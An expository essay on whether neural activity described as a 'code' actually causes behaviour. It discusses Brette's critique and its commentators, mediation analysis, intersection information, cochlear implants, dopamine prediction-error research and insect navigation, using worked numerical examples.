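This account doesn't restrict causes to individual events such as single spikes. A pan's temperature depends on the average energy of a huge number of molecules, and raising that temperature melts butter no matter which molecules move fastest. In a 2008 paper, Woodward applied this idea to recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys planning to reach for a target. He argued that if many different firing patterns would have led to the same reach, what those patterns have in common is a better choice of cause than the exact pattern, which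 is too specific.

Some coarse variables fail this test because the same value can have different effects depending on how it comes about. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol. Raising it has no definite effect on heart disease, because the result depends on whether low-density or high-density cholesterol rises. A spike count has the same problem if different arrangements of the same number of spikes have different effects.

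In the model above, whether a coding variable can be a cause depends on the receiver. Suppose four spikes arrive within 200 milliseconds, either spread out or in a burst, and a receiving cell fires when its voltage reaches 1.7 units.

| Arrival of the four spikes | Peak voltage in a fast cell (τ = 10 ms) | Peak voltage in a slow cell (τ = 100 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| One every 50 ms | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| One every 2 ms | 3.0 | 3.9 |

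The slow cell fires in both cases, and any arrangement of four spikes within 200 milliseconds would make it fire at least once. For this cell, a count of four is a cause of firing. The fast cell fires only to the burst, so an experimenter who set the count to four without specifying the timing could not predict what it would do. Both cells might receive branches of the same axon. *Present and future frameworks of theoretical neuroscience* (2020), which reports neuroscientists' discussions at a community workshop, draws a similar distinction between coding as a correlation, which mutual information can measure, and coding defined by the biophysical properties of the receiving cells. It also notes that one spike train could carry different information to different cells.

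Redescribing one neural code as another doesn't settle whether a coding variable is a cause. *Analog and digital codes in the brain* (2013) argues that rate codes and timing codes are not mutually exclusive, because one can reinterpret the timing of a spike as a high firing rate in a short window. But it also notes that a single spike train doesn't determine a unique underlying rate. An analyst has to choose how finely to divide time, and only the receiving cell's properties can make one choice a better description of causes than another.

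In much of the brain, the rate that matters is probably an average over many input neurons. *Neural Networks* explains that neurons there typically fire so seldom that the gap between two spikes is about as long as, or longer than, the time over which a receiving cell accumulates its input. A rate code therefore can't rely on a single input neuron. Averaging over many is plausible because a cell typically needs a hundred or more arriving spikes to fire once.

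Such an average can satisfy Woodward's condition. Take a cell with τ = 20 milliseconds that receives spikes from 1,000 neurons, each firing independently 10 times a second, for a total of 10,000 spikes a second. If the cell never fired, its voltage would settle around 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 units. If it fires and resets to zero whenever it reaches 150, it takes 20 × ln(200/50) ≈ 28 milliseconds to reach that threshold and fires about 36 times a second. Doubling the input rate raises the output to about 106 spikes a second, and it makes almost no difference which neurons supply the extra spikes or exactly when. The input rate is therefore a cause of the output rate.

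The population rate has this effect only while the inputs are independent. If all 1,000 neurons fired at the same instant, 10 times a second, the input rate would still be 10,000 spikes a second, but the cell would fire only 10 times a second instead of 36. A population rate can therefore be a cause even though its effect also depends on whether the inputs are independent, much as the effect of heart rate depends on the timing within each beat.

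Experiments on muscles and hearing show the same mixture. Adrian's successors treated the control of muscles as the model case of a rate code, but Brette notes that later research has undermined that view. In a 2017 study, for example, Kyle Srivastava, Samuel Sober and colleagues stimulated a breathing muscle in songbirds with short patterns of electrical pulses. Moving one pulse by a few milliseconds changed the air pressure the muscle produced, even though the number of pulses stayed the same. More pulses also usually produce more force, so both the number of pulses and their timing are causes.

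Cochlear implants are a large-scale intervention on the auditory nerve. Most send pulses at a fixed rate and vary their strength to follow slow changes in loudness in each frequency band. They discard most of the fine timing of natural spikes. Many users still understand speech well in quiet surroundings, which suggests that coarse features of nerve activity are enough for listeners to tell words apart. The same users usually have trouble with melodies and interaural time differences, for which fine timing matters more.

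The strong claim therefore does not hold for all counts and averages. Whether a given spike count is a cause depends on how the receiving cells respond to different arrangements of the same spikes, which a tuning curve does not show. Most reports that a rate encodes something leave its causal role open, so the weak claim applies to spikes as well as to blood signals.

### Loops, linear steps and the functions of parts

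A receiving cell's voltage doesn't remove the loops, so the premise about them needs a separate answer. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, argued that circular systems can consist of linear steps. A coding model runs in a line from input to encoder to decoder to output, but many such pairwise relations can together form a circle.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Neuron A's firing rate is 3 from an outside input plus half of B's rate, and B's rate is half of A's:

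A = 3 + 0.5B

B = 0.5A

If B starts silent, A fires at 3, which drives B to 1.5, which raises A to 3.75 and then B to 1.875, until the rates settle at A = 4 and B = 2. If an experimenter then silences B, A drops to 3, and if the experimenter silences A, B drops to 0. By Woodward's standard, each neuron's rate is therefore a cause of the other's, even though the two form a loop. But an experimenter who only recorded A and plotted its tuning curve would attribute its whole rate of 4 to the stimulus, although A itself contributes 1 of that through B.

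Barack and Jaegle also accuse Brette of a category mistake. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. In their view, the concept of coding has a linear structure, but the physical processes that carry out encoding and decoding need not. They add that one variable can encode another, in the sense of carrying Shannon information about it, without being part of an algorithm.

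That reply keeps the concept of encoding but gives up the causal explanation it was supposed to provide. Brette accepts that neurons encode in the sense that one variable carries information about another, which he calls correspondence. But saying that a decoder acts on what an encoder sends is a claim about causes, so its truth depends partly on the brain's causal structure.

Barack and Jaegle's argument from success is more substantial. Mathematicians have proved that recurrent neural networks can approximate a wide range of dynamical systems, and Barack and Jaegle cite networks whose discrete time steps capture continuous behaviour, such as handwriting, speech and the running of a simulated humanoid. But a recurrent network's state at each step has to contain everything from the past that the next step needs, and a spike count over the experimenter's time window doesn't. Barack and Jaegle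 say they disagree with Brette's objections that averages have no causal power and that rates "abstract time away", but they leave both aside for lack of space.

Barack and Jaegle's last dispute with Brette is about functions. He had argued in the target article that an organism has functions but its components do not, so no one can assign encoding or decoding to a part of the brain. They reply that biologists routinely assign functions to components. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys remove toxins from it, although these functions serve the organism's goals. A part's function can also be defined without goals, as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. And a coding model can include variables that matter to the animal's survival. Paramecium fits this reply well, since its spike has the function of reversing the cilia, which makes sense only because the animal needs to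 get away from obstacles. In his response, Brette allows that components have roles and insists only that one shouldn't study them as isolated pieces.

### The car park and the gears

In his response, Brette defends circular causality using two everyday systems. One is an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive late often can't park, and the boss, who comes in early and always finds a space, tells them to get up earlier. The correlation supports him, and so does an intervention, because any one employee who starts coming in earlier will find a space. But if everyone follows his advice, two people will still have nowhere to park.

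Brette grants that the boss is right in a narrow sense, "all else being equal", but calls this sense irrelevant to understanding how the car park works. This concedes a lot, because arrival time does cause an employee to get a space. An interventionist can accept this and still say that arrival time has no effect on how many employees get one, which the number of spaces determines. The boss mistakes a cause of who gets a space for a cause of how many employees do.

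The same mistake is easy to make about the brain. Two groups of neurons might inhibit each other, with the more active group determining whether an animal looks left or right. Extra activity in the "left" group would make the animal look left more often. But extra activity in both groups wouldn't necessarily make it look more often in both directions, because the groups compete for a single movement. An experiment that stimulates only one group can't show this.

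The other system consists of gears. Greater Manchester's public transport authority once ran an advertisement about making the city work together, illustrated with three gears, each meshing with the other two. Any two of them could turn without the third, but all three together cannot move. If the first turns clockwise, the other two must both turn anticlockwise, but they also mesh with each other, so they must turn in opposite directions. In general, a set of meshing gears can turn only if one can paint each gear in one of two colours without giving two touching gears the same colour.

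Brette concludes that studying pairs of gears in isolation won't explain why one set works and another jams. He is right that no single pair contains the answer, but facts about the pairs and how they connect are enough to explain it, and Barack and Jaegle defend this sort of analysis. The same is true of the two-neuron loop. If each neuron passed on 1.5 times the other's rate instead of half, the rates would climb without limit, from 3 to 4.5 to 9.75 and so on. The loop is stable only if the product of the two strengths is less than 1, which one can calculate from the separate strengths once one knows that they form a loop.

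Brette's better reply to Barack and Jaegle is that people don't normally apply the coding metaphor to each pair of elements. They write that a neuron encodes something in the outside world, not that it encodes another neuron. This kind of analysis would find that the angle of every gear in a working set carries information about the position of the crank. It would find no such information in the jammed set, and it would not show why. Linear steps can explain a circular system if they link its parts to one another, but a list of what each part correlates with outside the system can't.

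The strong claim therefore holds only as a claim about explanation. A coarse variable in a loop can be a cause, but showing that it is one doesn't explain how the loop works.

### The bureaucratic model

Brette sees a bureaucratic model behind coding explanations. A clerk looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and passes it on. The next clerk reads several forms, applies some rules and fills in another, perhaps for resemblance to Jennifer Aniston. Reading a form doesn't change it, and a form can sit on a desk for any length of time before anyone reads it. If a clerk changed a form without instructions, it would ruin the work of all the later clerks.

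He prefers this comparison to the more familiar one with computers, partly because people disagree about what counts as computation and partly because Adrian used the coding metaphor before computers were part of daily life. It also shows problems that the word "processing" tends to hide, such as what a clerk should write on the orientation form when the image shows a bush.

Neurons in the primary visual cortex change their tuning with the animal's task, so the same spikes can mean different things at different times. Gilbert and Li proposed in 2013 that this causes no confusion because higher areas have instructed the neurons, through feedback, which calculation to perform and interpret the returning signal accordingly. Brette asks what happens when several higher areas send instructions to the same neuron, and what coordinates those areas if they don't do so by acting on one another.

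Unlike a person reading a form on a desk, a receiving neuron can also change the sender and so alter the signals it receives. In several brain areas, a neuron that has just been strongly active releases cannabinoid-like molecules that travel back across the synapse and reduce its input for some seconds.

The comparison fits some coding explanations well, but not all of them. Jazayeri and Movshon's readout processes spikes as they arrive, and the cells that weight them could drive a movement directly. One could add feedback to such a model and the comparison still wouldn't fit. Brette has described a common way of thinking about codes, but he hasn't shown that everyone who talks about codes has to think that way.

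In his commentary, Fred Keijzer traced the causal problem beyond coding to the broader picture of an organism as an input-output device that turns stimuli into behaviour. Brette agrees that this picture excludes neural activity that runs by itself and that the environment only influences. Any activity that the stimulus doesn't explain then has to count as noise. In 1996 Amos Arieli and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats and found that much of this supposed noise was the cortex's own earlier activity. Responses to the same stimulus varied greatly, but the researchers could predict a single response quite well by adding the average response to the activity already under way when the stimulus appeared.

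If Keijzer is right, giving up the word "code" won't solve the problem. A researcher who writes only that a neuron "responds to" vertical bars, and averages away the differences between trials, still assumes that the stimulus determines the response. That assumption is accurate enough for some preparations. When Adrian and Zotterman hung weights on a frog's muscle and recorded from a fibre they had separated from the rest of the animal, the stimulus did determine the response, because the fibre's activity could no longer lead to movements that changed the stimulus.

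## What evidence would show that activity is used?

In an intact animal, a stimulus affects many neurons at once, and the activity of large groups of them may vary with it in the same way. Some of these neurons may influence the animal's behaviour while others only receive a copy of the signal. Tuning curves can't be used to distinguish the two, but several of Brette's commentators discussed kinds of evidence that might.

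### How much of an effect passes through a neuron

Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that systems neuroscientists mostly want to know about mediation, meaning how neurons contribute to the chain of causes from a stimulus to a behaviour. Most of the field's tools can't answer this question, but researchers assume an answer when they use words such as "encode" and "represent". Jones and Kording admit that they do this in their own papers too.

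Simple equations can make the question precise. Let S be the strength of a stimulus, N a neuron's spike count, and B the angle in degrees through which an animal turns its head. Suppose that

N = 2S

B = 0.3N + 0.9S

Raising S by one unit adds two spikes, which turn the head by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6°. The stimulus also acts through neurons that the experimenter hasn't recorded, and these add 0.9°. The total effect is 1.5° per unit, of which 0.6°, or 40%, passes through N.

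Now suppose that N = 2S as before, but B = 1.5S, so N has no effect on B. The recordings would look the same, because a stimulus of 10 units would still produce 20 spikes and a turn of 15°, and N would still correlate perfectly with B. But silencing N during that stimulus, which would reduce the turn to 9° in the first case, would leave it at 15° in this one.

Jones and Kording describe instrumental variable analysis, which estimates the effect of N on B from recordings alone by dividing the covariance of S and B by the covariance of S and N. Here that gives 1.5 / 2 = 0.75° per spike in both cases, although the true values are 0.3° and zero. The estimates are wrong because the method assumes that the stimulus affects behaviour only through N. That assumption would be fine, they write, "if the rest of the brain does not exist", and they suspect that talk of encoding relies on it too.

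Real neurons also vary from trial to trial, which seems to offer a way out. If N = 2S + U, where U is random variation, the experimenter can repeat one stimulus and check whether the animal turns further on trials with more spikes. With B = 0.3N + 0.9S, each extra spike goes with an extra 0.3°, which is the right answer. But U might be the animal's arousal, which could also affect the turn through other neurons:

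N = 2S + U

B = 1.5S + 0.3U

N has no effect on B in these equations. But U equals N − 2S, so the second equation becomes B = 0.3N + 0.9S, the same relation as before. Recording S, N and B therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases, however much data we collected. Adding ten spikes to N by experiment would distinguish them, because the head would turn 3° further in the first case and no further in the second.

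The estimate from repeated stimuli is correct only under these assumptions:

- Nothing unrecorded affects both the neuron and the behaviour, including anything the stimulus sets off elsewhere in the brain.
- The animal's decision, or its preparation to move, doesn't feed back to the neuron.
- An extra spike has the same effect whatever the stimulus.

Choosing stimuli at random rules out hidden causes that the stimulus shares with the neuron or the behaviour, but it does not help ensure that the assumptions on this list hold. Experimenters usually record a tiny proportion of an animal's neurons, so Jones and Kording conclude that estimates of mediation from recordings can be wrong by any amount.

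Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make it more believable that neural activity mediates the effect of a stimulus on behaviour: the activity correlates with both the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating the neurons abolishes the behaviour, activating them produces it, and the same activity doesn't appear in parallel pathways. They cite a 2016 study of larval zebrafish, whose brains are small and transparent enough to record almost in full. In it, Takashi Kawashima, Misha Ahrens and colleagues used whole-brain recordings and manipulations to trace a short-lived form of motor learning to neurons that release serotonin. Jones and Kording say that such experiments are rare and generally not feasible in mammals.

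The four requirements suit a behaviour that depends on one group of neurons. In the first example above, N mediates 40% of the effect but would fail two of the requirements, because silencing it only shortens the turn and other neurons mediate the rest of the effect in parallel. An experimenter who wants to know how much a neuron contributes should measure how much the behaviour changes, not just whether it survives.

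### Gulli's use of Bradford Hill

Epidemiologists have long had to judge causes without decisive experiments. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, described nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal. One was the strength of the association, as when cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. Another was what he called a biological gradient, in which the risk rises with exposure. The rate for heavy smokers was twenty to thirty times that of non-smokers. Hill didn't regard any of the nine as indispensable or as conclusive on its own.

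In *Beyond metaphors and semantics*, his commentary on Brette, Roberto Gulli proposed adapting Hill's viewpoints to neuroscience. He thinks that neuroscientists would gain more from agreed principles for inferring causes from many studies together than from rules about which words to use in each one. For a claim that some neurons contribute to a behaviour, the viewpoints come to roughly this:

| Hill's viewpoint | Evidence about neurons |
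|---|---|
| Strength | The activity predicts the behaviour closely |
| Consistency | Other laboratories, tasks and species give the same result |
| Specificity | The activity goes with this behaviour and few others |
| Temporality | The activity comes before the behaviour |
| Biological gradient | More activity goes with more of the behaviour |
| Plausibility | A known pathway could carry the effect |
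| Coherence | The claim agrees with other knowledge of the brain |
| Experiment | Changing the activity changes the behaviour |
| Analogy | Similar neurons have similar effects elsewhere |

Timing alone rules out the blood-oxygen signal as a cause of seeing a picture, because the signal peaks too late. A neuron whose activity merely reflects arousal shared across the brain is harder to rule out. Its activity could come before the turn, predict it closely and show a smooth gradient in every animal, so only an experiment would be likely to show that it doesn't cause the turn.

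Neuroscientists can do such experiments and tend to treat the results as conclusive. Gulli warns that a perturbation also yields a correlation, though a conditional one. An experimenter who silences neurons with light finds that the behaviour correlates with whether the light is on, given the particular task, the animal's state and any other effects of the light on its brain.

Briefly silencing neurons can make them look necessary for a skill that an animal can perform without them, as Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues showed in 2015. Silencing the motor cortex of trained rats disrupted a learned pattern of movements, yet the same skill recovers on its own after permanent damage to the motor cortex. The researchers found a similar discrepancy in songbirds and traced it to an area further downstream, which malfunctioned when it suddenly lost its usual input but returned to normal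 within days.

Despite Gulli's warning, perturbations provide stronger evidence than recordings. If the experimenter decides at random when to add spikes to N, the animal's arousal can't have caused those spikes, so the intervention must have caused any extra turning. But the effect may have come from something other than N that the intervention disturbed, and it may not occur under other conditions.

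### Intersection information

Neither mediation nor Hill's viewpoints specify which property of the activity matters, such as the number of spikes or their timing. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, addressed this by redefining the neural code. They count a feature of neural activity as part of the code for a task only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that information to choose the right action. They call this overlap intersection information. (A "feature" here means something like a spike count or the time of a first spike.)

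A feature can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice and still fail this test. Panzeri and colleagues imagine an animal that must go left for a green light and right for a blue one. Two neurons both fire early for green and late for blue, say about 20 and 40 milliseconds after the light comes on. An experimenter who knows when the light came on can tell its colour from the sum of the two spike times. But the neurons that receive these spikes may not have access to that starting time. Suppose they can detect only which neuron fired first, and the animal goes left when it was neuron 1. The sum of the spike times then predicts the colour and their difference predicts the choice, but the sum and difference are unrelated, so an animal that relied on these spikes would be right half the time.

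Detecting such cases requires looking at single trials. The simplest measure of intersection information is the probability that the stimulus decoded from the feature and the animal's choice are both correct on a given trial. Suppose that decoding succeeds on 80 trials out of 100 and the animal chooses correctly on 75. If the two were unrelated for each stimulus, both would succeed on about 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60 trials. If both succeed on 72, the animal does better when the neural activity is more accurate, choosing correctly on 72 of the 80 trials with correct decoding (90%) and only 3 of the other 20 (15%).

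Better evidence that an animal uses a neural feature is a link, on individual trials, between the animal's errors and errors in decoding the stimulus from that feature. This test is more demanding than matching thresholds, as researchers did with guinea pigs' hearing. Panzeri and colleagues show that the stimuli an animal finds hard can also be, on average, the ones that are hard to decode from the feature, even if the animal makes no use of it, because both may simply depend on how strong the stimulus is.

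A feature of neural activity may be strongly linked to an animal's choice only because it receives a copy of information that reaches the choice through another feature. Recording both features can help if they carry partly different information. But experimenters can rarely record every possible source, so Panzeri and colleagues hold that only an intervention can show whether the animal uses the feature. They propose imposing various values of the feature and checking whether the animal makes the choice that fits the stimulus one would decode from each value.

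Two studies of rodents' whiskers illustrate what an intervention can add to recordings. Zuo and colleagues (2015) recorded 459 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, in the somatosensory cortex of rats that felt a texture with their whiskers and turned to a drinking spout on the left or right. Spike counts and precise spike timing both carried intersection information, but timing carried more, and the two together carried more than either alone. O'Connor and colleagues (2013) studied mice that used their whiskers to locate a pole, and found that rate and timing both carried information about the stimulus and the choice. They then used light to activate neurons in the same part of the cortex when no pole was within reach. Raising the firing rate as the whiskers moved made the mice respond as if they had touched a pole, and adding information in the timing made no further difference.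 This shows that timing can look relevant in recordings but add nothing when an experimenter supplies it, though it doesn't refute the first study's result, because the tasks differ.

Intervention experiments also need recordings of natural activity. Zuo and colleagues found that even neighbouring neurons differed in their spike timing for a given texture. Activating them all together with light would erase those differences, so a lack of effect on the rat's choices wouldn't show that timing was irrelevant. An artificially imposed pattern can also affect behaviour strongly even if it seldom occurs naturally. Panzeri and colleagues therefore weight the result for each imposed pattern by how often that pattern occurs during normal perception.

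Intersection information shown by intervention is good evidence that an animal uses a feature in a task. It is much weaker evidence about content, because the calculation uses the experimenter's labels for the stimuli. If the green light in the example were also brighter than the blue one, an animal that responded only to brightness would produce the same scores.

### Cochlear implants

Some neural prostheses can be designed without assumptions about which activity the brain uses. A device that moves a robotic arm according to activity in a patient's motor cortex requires only a reliable correlation between that activity and the intended movement, as Jones and Kording point out. A cochlear implant works in the other direction. It puts activity into the nervous system, and the brain does the remaining processing.

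Brette had told Huetz and colleagues that stimulating the auditory nerve doesn't show that a coding variable has effects. Implants partly answer this objection because their designers control particular coding variables. Fibres from different places along the cochlea respond best to different frequencies. Physiologists established this by recording, and engineers copied the arrangement. The implant sends each frequency band to one of about 12 to 24 electrodes, with the high frequencies nearest the cochlea's entrance. Moving a train of pulses from one electrode to another generally changes the pitch the user hears, even if the pulses are otherwise the same. The place of activity in the nerve is therefore a cause of what people hear.

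It is less clear how much this reveals about normal hearing, because people can learn to use an unfamiliar code. In 1999 Stuart Rosen, Andrew Faulkner and Lesley Wilkinson simulated an implant for listeners with normal hearing and shifted every frequency band upwards, as happens when the electrodes don't reach far enough into the cochlea. At first the listeners understood almost none of the words in sentences, but after about three hours of practice they understood roughly 30%. An implant's success could therefore depend partly on what its user's brain has learned. Panzeri and colleagues make the same point about animals that learn to report artificial patterns of activity. Such experiments show what activity the brain can use, which may be more than it uses in ordinary perception.

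Unlike laboratory animals, implant users can describe what they hear, which is a great advantage in studying what neural activity conveys. When a user repeats a sentence, there is little doubt about what the stimulation conveyed. But recognizing the sentence depends on the whole pattern across the electrodes and on the listener's knowledge of language, so the repetition doesn't show what the activity of any single fibre means.

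### The best case: dopamine and prediction errors

In their commentary *From mental representations to neural codes*, Jon Gauthier and colleagues defended representation as a tool for explaining intelligent behaviour. They think researchers can avoid Brette's worries by requiring a proposed representation to explain evidence at several levels, from behaviour down to neurons. Their best example is the theory that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

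The theory began with behaviour. In the 1960s Leon Kamin discovered an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a sound predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the sound and a lamp together before the same food, the rat learns little about the lamp. The lamp precedes food just as reliably as the sound, so a mere pairing of events can't be enough for learning. A model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 explains the result by making learning depend on error:

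change in V(lamp) = α × (R − V(sound) − V(lamp))

V is the strength of each cue's association with food, R is the strength the food can support, and α is the learning rate. If V(sound) has reached 1 and R is 1, the error is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so V(lamp) stays at 0.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's temporal difference learning, an algorithm from computer science, extends this idea to events that unfold in time. At each moment it calculates

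δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward at that moment, V the expected future reward, and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, a drop of juice worth 1 unit produces the following errors:

| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A cue that predicts juice appears unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
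| The predicted juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys behave almost exactly this way. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more for unexpected rewards and for cues that predicted reward, didn't change their firing for fully expected rewards, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive.

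This was still a correlation, but a more informative one than a tuning curve for orientation. The same drop of juice produced a burst or no response depending on what the monkey expected, so the neurons weren't simply responding to a physical property of the stimulus. According to the theory, the brain also uses this activity to change what the animal expects next time, which researchers can test by changing the activity.

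According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the evidence remained almost entirely correlational until researchers had the technology to control dopamine neurons with precise enough timing. Optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons, made this possible. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues combined it with Kamin's blocking procedure. Their rats first learned that a sound predicted sucrose. The researchers then added a visual cue to the sound and gave the same sucrose. Because the sound already predicted the sucrose, there should have been no prediction error and no learning about the new cue. In one group, a laser activated the dopamine neurons as the rats received the sucrose. A second group got the same stimulation between trials, and a third got the laser light at the right time but lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for their neurons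 to respond.

The researchers later presented the visual cue without sucrose or stimulation. The rats that had received dopamine stimulation with the sucrose went to the sucrose port more than either comparison group. In Rescorla and Wagner's formula, the laser had supplied the missing error. If it added 0.5 to an error of zero and α were 0.2, for example, V(lamp) would rise by 0.1 on the first trial. The comparison with rats stimulated between trials shows that the timing mattered, and the comparison with rats lacking the protein rules out an effect of the laser light itself.

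Later work has extended this result. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two neutral images. Juice followed both, but after one of them the researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer that image, and their dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to it. Dudhabhate and Costa add that inhibiting dopamine neurons mimics negative prediction errors, and that other researchers have replicated the original recordings in different tasks and species and with different methods. Together, these findings show that brief dopamine activity at the right moment causes learning. The evidence does well on Hill's viewpoints, including consistency, plausibility and experiment, and is about as good as evidence of use gets in neuroscience.

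What the activity represents is much less settled. Steinberg's rats might have learned that the visual cue was valuable, as temporal difference learning in its standard form implies, or that it predicted sucrose in particular. Either would send them to the sucrose port. Other tests can distinguish the two possibilities, since a rat should work to turn on a cue that has become valuable in its own right. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, with and without reward. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even when that was another cue with no value, but the cues didn't acquire value themselves.

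Recordings of natural dopamine release provide similar evidence. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in two regions of rats' brains while the rats learned about neutral cues as well as rewards. Dopamine release correlated with errors in predicting reward, as the standard theory requires, but also with errors in predicting the neutral cues. The signal might therefore concern prediction errors in general, with reward being the case that most experiments tested.

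There may also be more than one kind of error. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* compared models with dopamine signals in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits and skilled movement. The signals best matched an error calculated from only the reward predicted by the current stimulus, not from all the reward the animal expects. Suppose a mouse expects 0.8 units of reward in total, 0.5 of them because of the stimulus. If it receives 1 unit, the standard error is 0.2, but the stimulus-based error is 0.5.

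In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge the theory's account of learning. They trained thirsty mice to associate a quarter-second tone with a drop of sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and another waited 600. In the usual models, the rate of learning per trial doesn't depend on the time between trials.

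| | 60 seconds between trials | 600 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training before they licked in anticipation, and removing nine out of ten trials did not change how long learning took. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. The Transmitter traces the model to a 2022 study by Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, who offered it as an alternative to temporal difference errors. Jeong also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The standard theory could fit this result if its learning rate were proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory does not predict that it should be.

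The standard theory has also gained support. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, researchers looked for the circuit that compares expected reward at one moment with expected reward at the next, which is the algorithm's central step. They replaced natural rewards with stimulation of dopamine axons in mice. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported that the finding strengthens the theory after several years of scrutiny. But Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning*, argue that bursts of dopamine also drive learned responses directly. Steinberg and colleagues tested their rats without stimulation, so a direct effect of the laser on behaviour can't explain their result, but it is a serious possibility in experiments that measure behaviour during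 stimulation.

Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine mostly conforms to a simple temporal difference model in tasks that such a model can solve, but departs from it when animals do something more complex. (Costa also led the study of neutral cues, so he has a stake in one side.) Tuning curves have the same problem. If reward is the only surprising thing in an experiment, an error about reward and an error about anything at all will look the same, and stimulating the neurons won't distinguish them. The dispute has still become more precise than most disputes about neural codes, because the rival theories predict different behavior from a rat after the same burst of dopamine.

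## Should neuroscientists keep the word "code"?

Dopamine researchers often write that neurons "encode" prediction errors, but they have also manipulated those neurons and tested rival accounts of what the errors concern. Researchers can therefore talk of codes and still look for evidence that the brain uses them. They can also skip that evidence without mentioning codes, for example by finding that a midbrain neuron's spike count rises as a sound moves to the right and concluding from this alone that the animal uses the count to locate the sound.

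| Statement | Does it use the coding metaphor? | Does a tuning curve support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The spike count rises as the sound moves right | No | Yes |
| The spike count encodes the sound's position, meaning only that the two varied together in this experiment | Yes | Yes |
| The animal relies on this neuron to locate sounds | No | No |
| The brain decodes the sound's position from this neuron | Yes | No |

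Inferring what an animal relies on from correlations is a mistake whether or not neuroscientists use the word "code". They disagree about whether "encodes" makes this mistake more likely, and whether the word is useful enough to justify the risk. Some commentators also think that brains literally contain codes, in which case neuroscientists could hardly do without the word.

### The bee and the sun

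The psychologist Randy Gallistel takes this literal view. In Shannon's theory, a message is a selection from a set of possible messages. Brette complains that in most experiments the experimenter supplies the set, but Gallistel holds that the structure of the brain determines it. For example, most people have three types of cone, so their anatomy limits the cones to combinations of three responses, whatever light enters the eye.

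Gallistel bases his argument for codes further inside the brain on navigation. A bee that steers by the sun has to allow for the sun's movement across the sky. Suppose the food is due east, at a compass direction of 90°, and the sun is at 150°. Subtracting the sun's direction from the course gives 90 − 150 = −60, so the bee must keep the sun 60° to its right. When the sun has moved to due south, the difference is 90 − 180 = −90, and the bee must keep the sun 90° to its right. A bee could instead remember which angle to hold at each hour, but it would need a separate list for every feeding place. Gallistel concludes that the bee's brain must subtract one direction from the other, and so must encode both.

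Brette replies that this evidence is purely behavioural, so it shows only that bees act as if they subtracted angles. A bee could get the same result with a cardboard disc that had one mark for the sun and one for the food. If it turned the disc until the first mark lined up with the sun, the second would point to the food, without any operation on numbers. Gallistel could answer that the disc's position encodes the angle. The two sides would then disagree only about what to call the mechanism.

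Research on fruit flies has since shown what it takes to get from behaviour to the brain. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon described a group of neurons whose pattern of activity follows the direction a fly is trying to keep. Other neurons were already known to follow the direction it is facing. When the researchers used light to impose a new pattern on the first group, the flies turned towards the corresponding direction. A third group of cells receives both signals and drives turning. In a simplified version of the model, with g for the goal direction and h for the heading,

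turning drive = k · sin(g − h)

A fly that faces 30° and has a goal of 90° gets a drive of 0.87k towards the goal. The drive falls to zero as the fly reaches 90°, and reverses if it turns too far. Reasoning like Gallistel's would have correctly suggested looking for a heading and a goal in the fly's brain. But the researchers needed recordings and stimulation to find them, and comparing the two produces a turn rather than a stored number.

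Brette also objects to treating neural codes as symbols that a brain can operate on. A symbol has to keep its meaning and remain available, but the meaning of a neural code depends on context, and researchers abstract the code from spikes that vanish as soon as they occur. Gallistel later argued, in *The physical basis of memory* (2021), that memories consist of symbols held in molecules inside cells. This avoids the problem of vanishing spikes, because molecules can last.

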